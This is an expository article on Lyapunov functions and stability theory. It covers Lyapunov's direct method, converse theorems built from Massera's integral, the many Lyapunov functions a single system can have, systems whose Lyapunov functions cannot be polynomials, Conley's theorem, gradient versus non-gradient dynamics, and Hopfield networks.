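# Lyapunov functions and the description of every stable system as a minimizer

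## Stable systems and functions that decrease along them

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls for as long as a system keeps moving and is lowest where the system comes to rest. It is a standard tool of stability theory, the mathematical study of whether a disturbed system will return to where it was. Lyapunov functions are named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov (1857–1918), who introduced them in 1892 to prove that systems settle. Every system that reliably settles has one, so any such system can truthfully be described as minimizing something, and people may be tempted to read a purpose into that description.

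### States, trajectories and attractors

A ball rolls with friction back and forth along a line through the bottom of a bowl. Its position x, measured from the bottom (negative on the left, positive on the right), and its velocity v together determine how it will move next. The pair (x, v) is the ball's state. Position alone is not enough, because a ball at the bottom may be at rest or moving.

A differential equation is a rule that gives the rate of change of each of these numbers at every possible state. Suppose that the pull towards the bottom grows in proportion to the distance, and the friction in proportion to the speed. In suitable units the rule is then

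dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −x − bv,

where b is the strength of the friction. The first equation only restates what velocity means. The second adds up the pull and the drag. Once the starting state is fixed, so is everything afterwards, and the path that the state follows through the plane of possible pairs (x, v) is a trajectory. With light friction the path is an inward spiral: the ball overshoots the bottom, turns, rolls back, and each time gets a little less far.

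The spiral closes in on the state x = 0, v = 0, where the ball is motionless at the bottom. This state is an equilibrium because every rate of change is zero there, so a system that starts there stays there. It is also an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories approach it. In the idealized bowl, the basin is the whole plane. In a real bowl it is smaller, because a ball that starts too high or too fast goes over the rim.

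An attractor can be a curve as well as a single point. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give a system in the plane with only one equilibrium, which repels nearby trajectories. Trajectories that start inside or outside the circle of radius one around this equilibrium spiral toward the circle and keep going round it. Most of what follows concerns the simpler case, where the attractor is an equilibrium.

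### Stable, asymptotically stable and unstable

If a frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is given a small push, it swings by a small amount forever. It stays close to its resting state but never returns to it. Such a resting state is called stable, which means that for any tolerance, however small, there is a starting distance such that every trajectory that begins within that distance of the resting state stays within the tolerance at all later times.

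With friction, the same pendulum swings less and less and comes to rest at the bottom. This resting state is asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The definition requires both conditions, so it excludes systems in which every trajectory converges to the resting state but some, starting arbitrarily close to it, first travel far away. An asymptotically stable state is globally asymptotically stable if its basin of attraction is the entire state space.

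A pendulum balanced exactly upright is also at rest, but the slightest nudge makes it fall. This resting state is unstable, meaning that for some tolerance, no starting distance is small enough to keep every trajectory within that tolerance of it.

### What Lyapunov wanted

In 1882 Pafnuty Chebyshev set his student Aleksandr Lyapunov a hard problem about the shapes that a rotating mass of liquid can take. According to Hatvani (2019), in *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, Lyapunov failed to solve it and took up a question he had met while working on it, whether the known shapes were stable. His general theory of stability followed in his doctoral thesis of 1892.

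Western mathematicians read the thesis in French, as Liapounoff's *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement* (1907), and its preface explains the motive. If one can solve a system's equations, one can judge its stability from the solutions, but usually one cannot solve them. The common practice was to drop every term except the linear ones (those simply proportional to the variables) and judge stability from what remained. Lyapunov objected that this replaces the problem with another one, which may be unrelated to the original. He wanted to know when the practice was sound, and to have methods for at least some of the cases where it was not.

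Lyapunov found one of those methods in an old theorem about energy. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had claimed that a frictionless mechanical system is stable wherever its potential energy has a minimum, and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet had given a short proof from the conservation of energy. According to Hatvani, Lyapunov discovered that Dirichlet's proof hardly depends on mechanics and works for any system of differential equations, provided that someone can find an "energy-like" function to replace energy. This is Lyapunov's second, or direct, method. The American mathematician Joseph LaSalle recounted in a 1964 talk, *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, that the method then went unused for half a century, until engineers and mathematicians in the Soviet Union took it up in the 1940s.

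### The direct method

Place the resting state at the origin, so that all the numbers in the state are zero there. A function V of the state is a Lyapunov function if it meets two conditions:

1. V is zero at the resting state and positive at every other state in the basin.
2. The rate of change dV/dt along the trajectory is negative at every state in the basin except the resting state.

To prove global stability, one normally adds a third condition, that V grows without limit as the state goes to infinity. Without this condition, a trajectory might go to infinity while V keeps decreasing, as Tedrake explains in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics* (2024).

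The second condition looks as if it required knowledge of the trajectories. It does not, and the whole usefulness of the method hangs on this. For a state with two numbers x and y, the chain rule of calculus gives

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂V/∂y)(dy/dt),

where ∂V/∂x is the slope of V in the x direction and ∂V/∂y its slope in the y direction. The slopes come from V, which one has chosen. The rates dx/dt and dy/dt are the right-hand sides of the differential equation, which one has been handed. So one can work out whether V is rising or falling at any given state by substitution, with no idea where the trajectory through that state came from or where it is going.

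That V decreases does not by itself prove that the state converges, because V could keep decreasing toward a limit above zero. Liapounoff proves convergence using only the two conditions and the continuity of the functions involved. In the plane, the argument runs as follows.

First, a trajectory that starts close enough to the origin stays near it. V is positive everywhere on a small circle around the origin, so its lowest value there, m, is positive. V is nearly zero close to the origin, so it is less than m throughout some smaller disc inside the circle, centered on the origin. A trajectory that starts in this disc begins with V below m, and V never rises along it. V is at least m everywhere on the circle, so the trajectory can't reach the circle.

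V also converges to zero. Suppose it levelled off at some positive value instead. V is lower than that value on a small disc around the origin, so the trajectory would stay outside the disc, in the ring between it and the circle. V is falling at every state in the ring, and because the ring is closed and bounded, V's rate of fall there has a minimum greater than zero. V would therefore fall forever at no less than this rate and eventually become negative, which is impossible because V is never negative.

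Finally, the state approaches the origin as V falls to zero. By the reasoning of the first step, V is at least some positive amount everywhere outside any given circle around the origin, however small. Once V drops below that amount, the state is inside the circle and cannot leave it.

The same method can identify part of a basin of attraction. Tedrake takes the one-variable system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, for which dV/dt = −x² + x⁴. This is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so every trajectory that starts in that interval converges to zero. Here the interval happens to be the whole basin, and a trajectory that starts just outside it, at 1.1 for example, moves away from zero.

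Definitions of a Lyapunov function vary. Jongeneel (2026), in *On global Lyapunov functions being Morse*, reserves the term for the strict version above, in which V falls at every state but one. A textbook at Stephen F. Austin State University (2020) allows the rate of change to be zero at isolated moments. The definition LaSalle (1966) adopted in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* is broader still. It counts the function that equals zero everywhere as a Lyapunov function for any system, though he added that this function gives no information. Only the strict version is of much interest for the claim that stable systems are minimizers, because a function that is only required never to rise could stay constant.

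### The damped spiral

A system simple enough to check by hand is

dx/dt = −x − 2y,  dy/dt = 2x − y.

The −x and −y terms pull the state towards the origin, and the terms with a 2 turn it anticlockwise. Take V = (x² + y²)/2, half the squared distance from the origin. Its slopes are x and y, so

dV/dt = x(−x − 2y) + y(2x − y) = −x² − 2xy + 2xy − y² = −(x² + y²).

V therefore falls at the rate x² + y², which is positive everywhere except at the origin. All three conditions hold, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

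Unlike most systems, this one can be solved exactly, so we can compare the solution with the behavior of V. Since x² + y² is 2V, V always falls at a rate of twice its present value. It therefore shrinks as e^(−2t), while the distance from the origin shrinks as e^(−t). The state also turns around the origin at a constant two radians per unit of time. The distance drops by a factor of about 23 in each full turn, so a plot of the trajectory shows barely two loops before the curve is too close to the origin to see.

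The 2xy terms, which came from the rotation, cancelled in the calculation. Replacing 2 with 200 in both equations makes the state rotate a hundred times as fast, but V decreases exactly as before.

### The ball's energy and LaSalle's principle

For the ball the obvious candidate is its energy, E = v²/2 + x²/2, the sum of a kinetic and a potential part. It is zero at rest at the bottom and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

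dE/dt = v(−x − bv) + xv = −bv².

Without friction, b is zero and the energy stays constant. By Lyapunov's first theorem, this is enough to prove that the resting state is stable, but it also means that the ball never settles. With friction, the energy never increases, but it does not meet the second condition. Each time the ball turns round on the side of the bowl, its velocity is zero for an instant. Friction removes no energy at that instant, so dE/dt is zero even though the ball is not in its resting state.

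The ball loses energy over any stretch of time, however short, but the middle step of the proof works only if the rate of loss stays above some positive minimum throughout the ring around the origin. The ring now contains states where v = 0, and the rate there is zero, so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. The argument leaves open the possibility that the ball loses energy more and more slowly and ends up hanging partway up the side.

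By LaSalle's principle, if V never increases and a trajectory stays within a bounded region, the trajectory approaches the largest invariant set on which dV/dt = 0. A set of states is invariant if every trajectory that starts in it remains in it. Evgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii published a special case in 1952, and Krasovskii published the general result in 1959, a year before LaSalle.

A bounded trajectory must keep coming back arbitrarily close to some states, called its limit points. V approaches a single value along the trajectory, so it has that value at every limit point. If the rule of motion does not change with time, a trajectory that starts at a limit point passes only through limit points of the first trajectory. V is therefore constant along this second trajectory, so dV/dt is zero along it.

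For the ball, the states with dE/dt = 0 are those with v = 0, where the ball is motionless at any height. If x is not zero, the second equation gives dv/dt = −x, so the ball immediately starts moving and leaves this set of states. It can remain motionless only at the bottom. That single state is the largest invariant set, so the ball converges to it.

The proviso about the rule of motion is necessary. LaSalle considers a ball whose friction grows with time, as if the bowl were full of setting glue: dv/dt = −x − (2 + eᵗ)v. As before, its energy never increases. But one of its trajectories is x = 1 + e^(−t), on which the ball starts at 2 and approaches 1, never reaching the bottom of the bowl at 0.

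Another way around the difficulty is to use a function other than the energy. With b = 1, the function W = 3x²/2 + xv + v² is positive away from the resting state and falls at the rate x² + v², so it passes the strict test without LaSalle's invariance principle. W corresponds to no familiar physical quantity. Hatvani remarks that this is common for useful Lyapunov functions, even in mechanics.

Finding a Lyapunov function is often hard. There is no general recipe, and Barbashin, who wrote a book on the subject, called it a mixture of luck and art. But such functions do exist for asymptotically stable resting states, and *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys the theorems that establish this. So the ball minimizes W, the damped spiral minimizes half its squared distance from the origin, and any other system that settles minimizes some function, although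 people still disagree about whether a ball in a bowl is optimizing anything. If a decreasing function is always available, what do we learn about a system from being told that it minimizes V?

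## Why every asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function

Lyapunov's direct method uses a Lyapunov function to prove that a system is stable. A converse theorem assumes that the system is asymptotically stable and proves that such a function exists, whether or not anyone can write it down.

### The converse theorem

Suppose that the origin is an asymptotically stable resting state of the system dx/dt = f(x), where x is now the whole list of numbers in the state and f is continuous and does not change with time. Then there is a function V on the whole basin of attraction that is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and strictly falling along every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin. V can also be smooth, meaning differentiable any number of times, and can grow without limit as x approaches the edge of the basin, or as x goes to infinity if the basin has no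 edge.

Lyapunov proved this for linear systems in his thesis. In 1949 José Luis Massera proved the general case for a continuously differentiable f and obtained a V with continuous first derivatives. Kellett reports that Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil then each proved the theorem with a smooth V, in papers they submitted within two months of each other in 1955. Both required f to be only continuous, and Kurzweil did not assume that each starting state has a single trajectory. In 1969 F. Wesley Wilson extended the theorem from resting points to larger attracting sets, such as closed curves.

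If f changes with time, asymptotic stability guarantees a Lyapunov function only if the trajectories also converge at a rate that does not depend on when they start.

### Adding up the future

If a system reaches its resting state, the time left until it arrives decreases along the way and could serve as a Lyapunov function. But most trajectories approach the resting state forever without reaching it, so the time left is infinite. To get a finite value, Massera weighted each future moment according to how far from rest the system will then be.

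Write φ(τ, x) for the state that the system reaches a time τ after leaving x, and |φ(τ, x)| for its distance from the origin. Let α be an increasing function of distance that is zero at zero. Then define

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ.

V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. When the system moves on for an instant, the future that remains is the old future with its first instant cut off, so the total drops by exactly what that instant contributed:

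dV/dt = −α(|x|).

This is negative everywhere except at the origin. Apart from the fact that trajectories converge, no property of the system entered the calculation.

For the damped spiral, the distance from the origin shrinks as e^(−τ). With α(s) = s² and a starting distance r, the integral is r²∫e^(−2τ)dτ = r²/2. This is half the squared distance, the same function used earlier to prove the spiral stable.

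The integral must be finite, so α has to be chosen with care. For example, the solution of dx/dt = −x³ starting from x₀ is x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t), which approaches zero slowly. The squared distance shrinks like 1/t, so its integral over time is infinite. The fourth power of the distance shrinks like 1/t², and its integral is x₀²/2. Choosing α(s) = s⁴ therefore gives V = x²/2, and differentiating V along solutions confirms that dV/dt = −x⁴.

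Massera's lemma guarantees that some α always works. For all trajectories that start in a given closed and bounded part of the basin, asymptotic stability implies that a single curve g(t), decreasing to zero, bounds their distances from the origin at every time t. Let T(s) be the time at which g has dropped to s, and let α(s) = e^(−T(s)). At time t every trajectory is within g(t) of the origin, so its weight is at most e^(−t), and the whole integral is at most 1. The weights can be extremely small. For dx/dt = −x³ and starting distances up to 1, this α gives a state at distance 0.1 a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²².

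The lemma also requires the slope of α to shrink fast enough to outweigh the rate at which neighbouring trajectories can separate. Without this, V might be finite but not differentiable. Megretski gives a proof of a few lines in the MIT lecture *Storage Functions And Stability Analysis* (2003) by asking only that α go to zero quickly enough.

For some systems, a Lyapunov function can be built from only a finite stretch of the future trajectory. Suppose that the distance from equilibrium after a time t is never more than Ke^(−λt) times the starting distance, for some constants K and λ. Wu (2020), in *Intrinsic Construction of Lyapunov Functions on Riemannian Manifold*, defines V as the integral of the distance over a time window of length δ, starting now. The window moves forward with the system, so dV/dt is the distance at the end of the window minus the distance now. This is negative once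 δ exceeds (ln K)/λ. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) gives a similar theorem that allows more choice in which function of the distance to integrate.

The infinite integral can also be used to find the basin. For dx/dt = −x + x³, whose basin is the interval between −1 and 1, the choice α(s) = s² gives V = −½ ln(1 − x²), which goes to infinity at exactly −1 and 1. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov preferred to rescale such functions to run from 0 to 1, with 1 at the edge of the basin. Here the rescaled function is 1 − e^(−2V), which equals x².

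Evaluating V at a single state by this construction requires knowing the system's entire future trajectory from that state. The direct method was valuable because it didn't require that knowledge. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025), in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, point out that anyone who could solve the equation from every starting state could check stability directly, without a Lyapunov function. So if V comes from Massera's integral, it is circular to say that the state goes to the origin because the system minimizes V, since V is itself computed by integrating along the rest of the trajectory.

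When V comes from somewhere else, as the ball's energy comes from mechanics, checking that it never rises tells us something about the system that we had not already assumed. Knowing only that V exists is also useful. On a ring around the resting state, V falls at no less than some minimum rate, so it still falls there after a small enough change to f, and the altered system stays close to the old resting state. The integral is also what control engineers call a controller's cost-to-go, the total cost still to come from a given state.

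### Linear systems

A linear system has the form dx/dt = Ax, where A is a square matrix of constants. For such systems nobody has to solve for the trajectories, because the search for V comes down to ordinary algebra. Try V = xᵀPx, a sum of squares and products of the state's numbers whose coefficients come from a symmetric matrix P. (The superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns.) Differentiating gives

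dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

If P satisfies

AᵀP + PA = −Q,

then V falls at the rate xᵀQx. A symmetric matrix Q is positive definite if xᵀQx is positive for every x other than zero. Lyapunov's theorem is that, whichever positive definite Q one picks, the equation has a positive definite solution P if and only if the origin is asymptotically stable. That solution is unique.

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, prove the existence of P by writing it as an integral,

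P = ∫₀^∞ e^(tAᵀ) Q e^(tA) dt.

The matrix e^(tA) maps a starting state to the state a time t later, so xᵀPx is Massera's integral again, with xᵀQx as the weight. The derivative of the integrand in t is Aᵀ times the integrand plus the integrand times A. The integral of that derivative is the integrand's final value, zero, minus its initial value, Q.

The ball with friction b = 1 makes a good example. Write V = px² + 2qxv + rv² and substitute dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x − v:

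dV/dt = −2qx² + 2(p − q − r)xv + 2(q − r)v².

If we want V to fall at the rate x² + v², we choose the identity matrix for Q. Then q = 1/2, r = 1 and p = 3/2, so V = 3x²/2 + xv + v². This is W, the function that passed the strict test that energy failed. It matches no familiar physical quantity, but it equals the squared distance from rest in the plane of positions and velocities, added up over the ball's entire future.

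### One system, many functions

Each Q gives a different P, so a stable linear system has infinitely many quadratic Lyapunov functions. For the damped spiral one can see how far they differ by trying V = x² + ky² with a positive constant k. Substituting dx/dt = −x − 2y and dy/dt = 2x − y gives

dV/dt = −2[x² + 2(1 − k)xy + ky²].

The expression in brackets is positive at every state except the origin exactly when (1 − k)² is less than k, which means k lies between (3 − √5)/2 and (3 + √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. With k = 3 the function fails because x² + 3y² increases at some states. At (2, 1), for example, it increases at a rate of 2.

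So x² + y²/2 and x² + 2y² both fall along every trajectory of the spiral, but they rank the states (1, 0) and (0, 1.2) differently. The first function is 1 at (1, 0) and 0.72 at (0, 1.2), so (0, 1.2) is the better state if lower is better. The second is 1 at (1, 0) and 2.88 at (0, 1.2), so (0, 1.2) is much worse. We can't tell which ranking is right by observing the spiral, because both functions correctly describe the same motion.

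A system with one Lyapunov function V has many more. If h is any smooth function that is zero at zero and has a positive slope everywhere, then h(V) is also a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is the slope of h times dV/dt. For example, x² + y² gives log(1 + x² + y²), which ranks states in the same order but with different gaps between them. Megretski (2003), in *Finding Lyapunov Functions*, observes that if functions do not increase along a system's trajectories, neither do their sums or positive multiples. Sums and positive multiples of strict Lyapunov functions are also strict Lyapunov functions.

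All these functions have their minimum at the resting state, and each is lower at the later of any two states on the same trajectory. But two states p and q on different trajectories can be ranked in either order, depending on the function. Massera's integral shows why. Its weight need not depend on distance alone, so α can be replaced with any suitable positive function of the state. The path from q never passes through p, so a tall bump in the weight around p can be made narrow enough to miss that path. Adding this bump raises V(p) as much as one likes and leaves V(q) unchanged. Adding a bump around q instead can make V(q) larger than V(p) in the same way.

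The convergence of a system therefore determines where V has its minimum, but very little else about V. Requiring the motion to be steepest descent on V does not determine a unique V either, because for each V there are metrics in which the motion is steepest descent.

### Simple rules without simple functions

The converse theorem promises a V but puts no limit on how complicated it has to be. Linear systems always have a quadratic one. One might expect a system whose rule is a polynomial to have a polynomial one. In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a counterexample that is only one term away from being linear:

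dx/dt = −x + xy,  dy/dt = −y.

The function V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves that the origin is globally asymptotically stable. It is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and grows without limit. Writing s for x²/(1 + x²), which is at least 0 and less than 1, we get

dV/dt = −2(s − sy + y²) = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Both terms in the square brackets are at least zero, and both equal zero only when x and y are zero. So V decreases everywhere except at the origin.

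Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, use the exact solution to explain why no polynomial can be a Lyapunov function for this system. While y is large, the xy term drives x away from zero, and x can return only after y decays. A trajectory that starts at (c, 2c), with c greater than 1, reaches (e^(2(c−1)), 2) after a time ln c. If c is 10, x grows from 10 to about 66 million in 2.3 units of time. A Lyapunov function must be lower at the second state than at the first. But as c increases, a polynomial grows only like a power of c at the first state and exponentially in c at the second, so for large c it is higher at the second. The logarithm grows slowly enough to avoid this problem. For c = 10, log(1 + x²) + y² drops from about 405 to 40. Ahmadi and El Khadir also show that a ratio of two polynomials fails for the same reason as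 a polynomial.

In that example, the trouble arises only far from the origin, because x² + y² works close to it, where the xy term hardly matters. Other systems have no simple V even near the origin. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018), by Ahmadi and El Khadir, gives a stable system in the plane, defined by degree-seven polynomials with rational coefficients, that has no analytic Lyapunov function in any neighbourhood of the origin. A function is analytic if it equals its own power series near each point, as polynomials, exponentials and sines do.

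There remained a hope for homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, so that scaling the state up only speeds the motion up. Ahmadi had conjectured that stable systems of this kind always have a polynomial V, and he and Parrilo later restated the conjecture as an open problem. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system in the plane whose coefficients are whole numbers, and checked the main result in the proof language Lean. In terms of the distance r and the angle θ it is

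dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ),  dθ/dt = r².

Twice in each turn around the origin, the state moves outwards until its distance has grown about 34-fold. Over the full turn the distance still shrinks by a factor of about 535. A Lyapunov function has to fall during the outward stretches too, so its value at a given distance must depend strongly on the angle. Liu and Fitzsimmons found one that does,

V = r² e^(−5 sin 2θ),

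which falls at the rate 2r²V. At equal distances it is about 22,000 times as high in one diagonal direction as in the other. They prove that no polynomial and no analytic function can vary with the angle in the way that the motion demands.

These failures rule out one way of deciding stability by computer. For any fixed degree, a known algorithm can decide whether a polynomial Lyapunov function of at most that degree exists near the resting state. If every stable polynomial system had such a function, with a degree we could compute in advance, a computer could always decide whether a polynomial system is stable. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked in the 1970s whether any algorithm can decide this, and Liu and Fitzsimmons still described the question as open in July 2026.

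### The shape of V at its lowest point

Even if V has no simple formula, it might still have a simple shape near its minimum. A minimum is non-degenerate if V has positive curvature there in every direction. For example, x² has a non-degenerate minimum at zero, but x⁴ does not, because its curvature there is zero. Jongeneel asked in October 2026 whether every globally asymptotically stable system has a smooth V with a non-degenerate minimum.

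If a stable resting state is hyperbolic, meaning that the linear terms of f alone would bring nearby states to it exponentially fast, then the system has a Lyapunov function that is quadratic near the origin. The linear terms supply a quadratic V near the origin, and the converse theorem supplies a smooth V everywhere. Jongeneel blends the two across a ring around the origin so that the combined function still decreases along trajectories there.

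Without hyperbolicity the answer can be no. His counterexample, for any positive ε, is

dx/dt = −εx³ + y,  dy/dt = −x³ − y³.

The function V = x⁴/4 + y²/2 decreases at the rate εx⁶ + y⁴, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable. The minimum of V is degenerate because its second derivative in x is zero at the origin, and every other smooth Lyapunov function for this system must have a degenerate minimum too. Suppose one had a nondegenerate minimum, so that near the origin it looked like (ax² + 2bxy + cy²)/2, with a and c positive. Very close to the origin, only the y in the first equation matters. It changes the function at the rate axy + by², which is positive when y > 0 and x > |b|y/a, so the function would increase there.

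Hyperbolicity is sufficient but not necessary, since dx/dt = −x³ is not hyperbolic and x² is a suitable Lyapunov function for it. Jongeneel gives a necessary condition on the linear part of f but leaves the full characterization open.

If the answer to this question had been yes in five dimensions, it would have implied the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Jongeneel's counterexample ruled out that route to a proof. The conjecture would also follow if, in five dimensions, one could continuously deform any possible Lyapunov function into any other, with every function along the way still a possible Lyapunov function. Kvalheim (2025) had proved this implication in *Differential Topology of the Spaces of Asymptotically Stable Vector Fields*, and had also proved that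 such deformations are always possible in every dimension except four and five.

### Motion that never settles

Everything so far depends on asymptotic stability. A frictionless pendulum, for example, has no strict Lyapunov function. It returns to its starting state after every swing, so a function of the state must return to its starting value and can't strictly decrease along the way. The best available substitute is energy, which stays constant.

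Some stable resting states are not the unique lowest point of any continuous function that never rises along the motion. Megretski describes an example on a line, where other resting states accumulate at zero from both sides and every state between two neighbouring resting states drifts away from zero. Zero is stable because the drift stops at the next resting state. But a continuous function that never rises along this motion must be at least as high at zero as at any nearby point.

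For a limit cycle, a closed curve that nearby trajectories approach, a Lyapunov function can describe the approach but not the motion around the curve. Suppose the distance from the origin obeys dr/dt = r(1 − r²) while the state rotates about the origin at a constant angular speed. Every trajectory except the one at rest at the origin approaches the circle r = 1 and keeps going round it. The function V = (r² − 1)² falls at the rate 4r²(r² − 1)² as the state approaches the circle. On the circle V stays at zero, whatever the direction or speed of rotation.

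Chaotic attractors have the same limitation because a typical trajectory on one keeps returning arbitrarily close to states it has already visited, though it never repeats exactly. If a continuous function fell from 5 to 4 along such a trajectory, it would have to rise almost to 5 again when the trajectory next returned close enough to where the value was 5.

In 1978 the American mathematician Charles Conley published a theorem that covers all these cases. It applies to any continuous flow on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded region that trajectories do not leave. Conley called a state chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the flow and making occasional small jumps, however small the jumps must be and however long one must follow the flow between them. He proved that every such flow has a complete Lyapunov function, which is a continuous function that strictly decreases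 along trajectories outside the chain recurrent set. Within that set, the function is constant on each group of states that can all be reached from one another in this way.

For the limit cycle on the disc r ≤ 2, the chain recurrent set consists of the origin and the circle, and (r² − 1)² is a complete Lyapunov function. For the frictionless pendulum with its energy capped below the amount needed to go over the top, every state is chain recurrent, so a constant function satisfies the theorem.

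A system can lack a strict Lyapunov function even if every trajectory converges to the same resting state. Let a point move round a circle according to dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ. It is at rest at θ = 0 and moves forward everywhere else, so every trajectory converges to θ = 0. But a point that starts just past θ = 0 has to go all the way round to get back, so the resting state is not asymptotically stable. A tiny jump across the resting state completes the loop, which makes every state on the circle chain recurrent. A strict Lyapunov function would have to be continuous and decrease along the whole loop. This is impossible because it would approach the same value, its value at θ = 0, at both ends.

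## Gradient dynamics and non-gradient dynamics

A Lyapunov function falls along every trajectory, but the trajectory need not take the steepest way down. A system that always does is a gradient system. In the plane its equations are

dx/dt = −∂V/∂x,  dy/dt = −∂V/∂y.

The two slopes on the right make up the gradient of V, written ∇V. This is an arrow that points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The steepest direction depends on the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. The metric here is the ordinary one from school geometry, but with some other metric even the damped spiral becomes a gradient system.

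### The symmetry test

The system dx/dt = f(x, y), dy/dt = g(x, y) is a gradient system if there is a function V such that f = −∂V/∂x and g = −∂V/∂y. Then ∂f/∂y and ∂g/∂x must be equal at every state, because both are −∂²V/∂x∂y and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. With more than two variables, the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector field must be symmetric. If the state space has no holes, this condition is also sufficient, because integrating the field from the origin to a given state gives the same number along every path, and V is minus that number.

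A system with a single variable is always a gradient system, because it has no cross-derivatives to compare. The earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, for instance, is steepest descent on x²/2 − x⁴/4.

The damped spiral has f = −x − 2y and g = 2x − y. Since ∂f/∂y is −2 and ∂g/∂x is 2, the spiral fails the test for gradient dynamics at every state. V = (x² + y²)/2 still decreases as the state approaches the origin. Steepest descent on this V would head straight for the origin, whereas the spiral always moves at an angle of about 63 degrees to that direction. Moving at any angle below 90 degrees lowers V, so V would still decrease if the 2s were replaced by 200s, which would increase the angle to about 89.7 degrees.

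*Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (Pagliara and Leonard, 2019) lists the standard properties of gradient systems. The resting states are exactly those where ∇V is zero. Everywhere else, V falls at the rate |∇V|², and the trajectory crosses the level curves of V at right angles. Because V always falls along a moving trajectory, the trajectory can't return to a state it has left.

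Any system with a strict Lyapunov function shares that last property. The damped spiral has such a function but still oscillates as it approaches rest, with x changing sign again and again. A gradient system can't do this near a resting state where the linear terms decide the motion. For a gradient system, the matrix A of those terms is minus the matrix of second derivatives of V, so it is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a direction along which the state moves in a straight line, with its distance from rest changing as e^(λt). A symmetric matrix has enough of these directions, all at right angles, that every linear motion is a sum of motions along them. The spiral's eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i, where −1 gives the rate of decay and 2 gives the rate of turning.

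A system can have real eigenvalues without being a gradient system. With friction b = 3, the ball in the bowl has eigenvalues of about −0.38 and −2.62, so it returns to the bottom without oscillating. It still fails the symmetry test, because the derivative of dx/dt = v with respect to v is 1, while the derivative of dv/dt = −x − bv with respect to x is −1.

### Descending and circling

The velocity of the damped spiral is the sum of two simpler velocities:

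(−x − 2y, 2x − y) = (−x, −y) + (−2y, 2x).

The first part, (−x, −y), is −∇V for V = (x² + y²)/2. On its own, it would move the state straight to the origin. The second part, (−2y, 2x), is perpendicular to ∇V, since x(−2y) + y(2x) = 0, so on its own it would move the state around a circle on which V is constant. Only the first part decreases V.

The limit-cycle system dr/dt = r(1 − r²), with constant turning speed, splits in the same way if V = (r² − 1)²/4. On the circle r = 1, the gradient of V is zero, so only the rotation remains. *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor* (2015) also concludes that the non-gradient part drives all motion on the cycle in biological oscillators generally.

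A split of this kind looks like a discovery about the system, but one can take any smooth function whatever, subtract its steepest descent from the velocity, and call what is left the remainder. Zhou, Aliyu and colleagues (2012), in *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems*, therefore compare several extra conditions that make the split definite. Their test case is a nonlinear spiral,

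dx/dt = −x + y²,  dy/dt = −y − xy.

The best-known condition, due to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, is that the remainder has no sources or sinks. One function that meets this condition is U = (x² + y² + xy²)/2, with remainder (3y²/2, 0). But U is not a Lyapunov function, because at the state (−1, 2), where the velocity is (5, 0), U rises at a rate of 5.

Zhou and colleagues prefer to require that the remainder be perpendicular to the gradient of V. Then V falls at the rate |∇V|², as it does in a true gradient system. For their spiral, this condition again allows V = (x² + y²)/2, with remainder (y², −xy). For the damped spiral, among the Lyapunov functions c(x² + ky²) tried earlier, with c and k positive, only the one with c = 1/2 and k = 1 satisfies the condition. So far the condition is only a mathematical preference, but random noise will give it a physical meaning.

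### Networks that settle and networks that cycle

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) showed how a network of very simple neurons could act as a memory. He described recall as a flow through the space of the network's states, with memories as the places where the flow ends. A partial or damaged pattern flows to the complete one if it starts in that memory's basin of attraction.

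In the usual version each neuron i has a value sᵢ of +1 or −1, and a weight wᵢⱼ gives the influence of neuron j on neuron i. No neuron influences itself. At each step one neuron adds up its input, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. If the total is zero it stays as it was. The energy of the network is

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

If the weights are symmetric, meaning that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, the part of E that involves neuron i is −sᵢhᵢ. A neuron changes value only when sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, so each change takes this part from |hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and lowers E by 2|hᵢ|. A network of n neurons has only 2ⁿ states, so E cannot fall forever, and the network must reach a state in which no neuron changes.

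The network may not settle if its neurons update simultaneously. Two neurons with weights of +1 in both directions settle if they update one at a time. But if they start with opposite values and update together, each takes the other's old value, and they keep swapping for ever.

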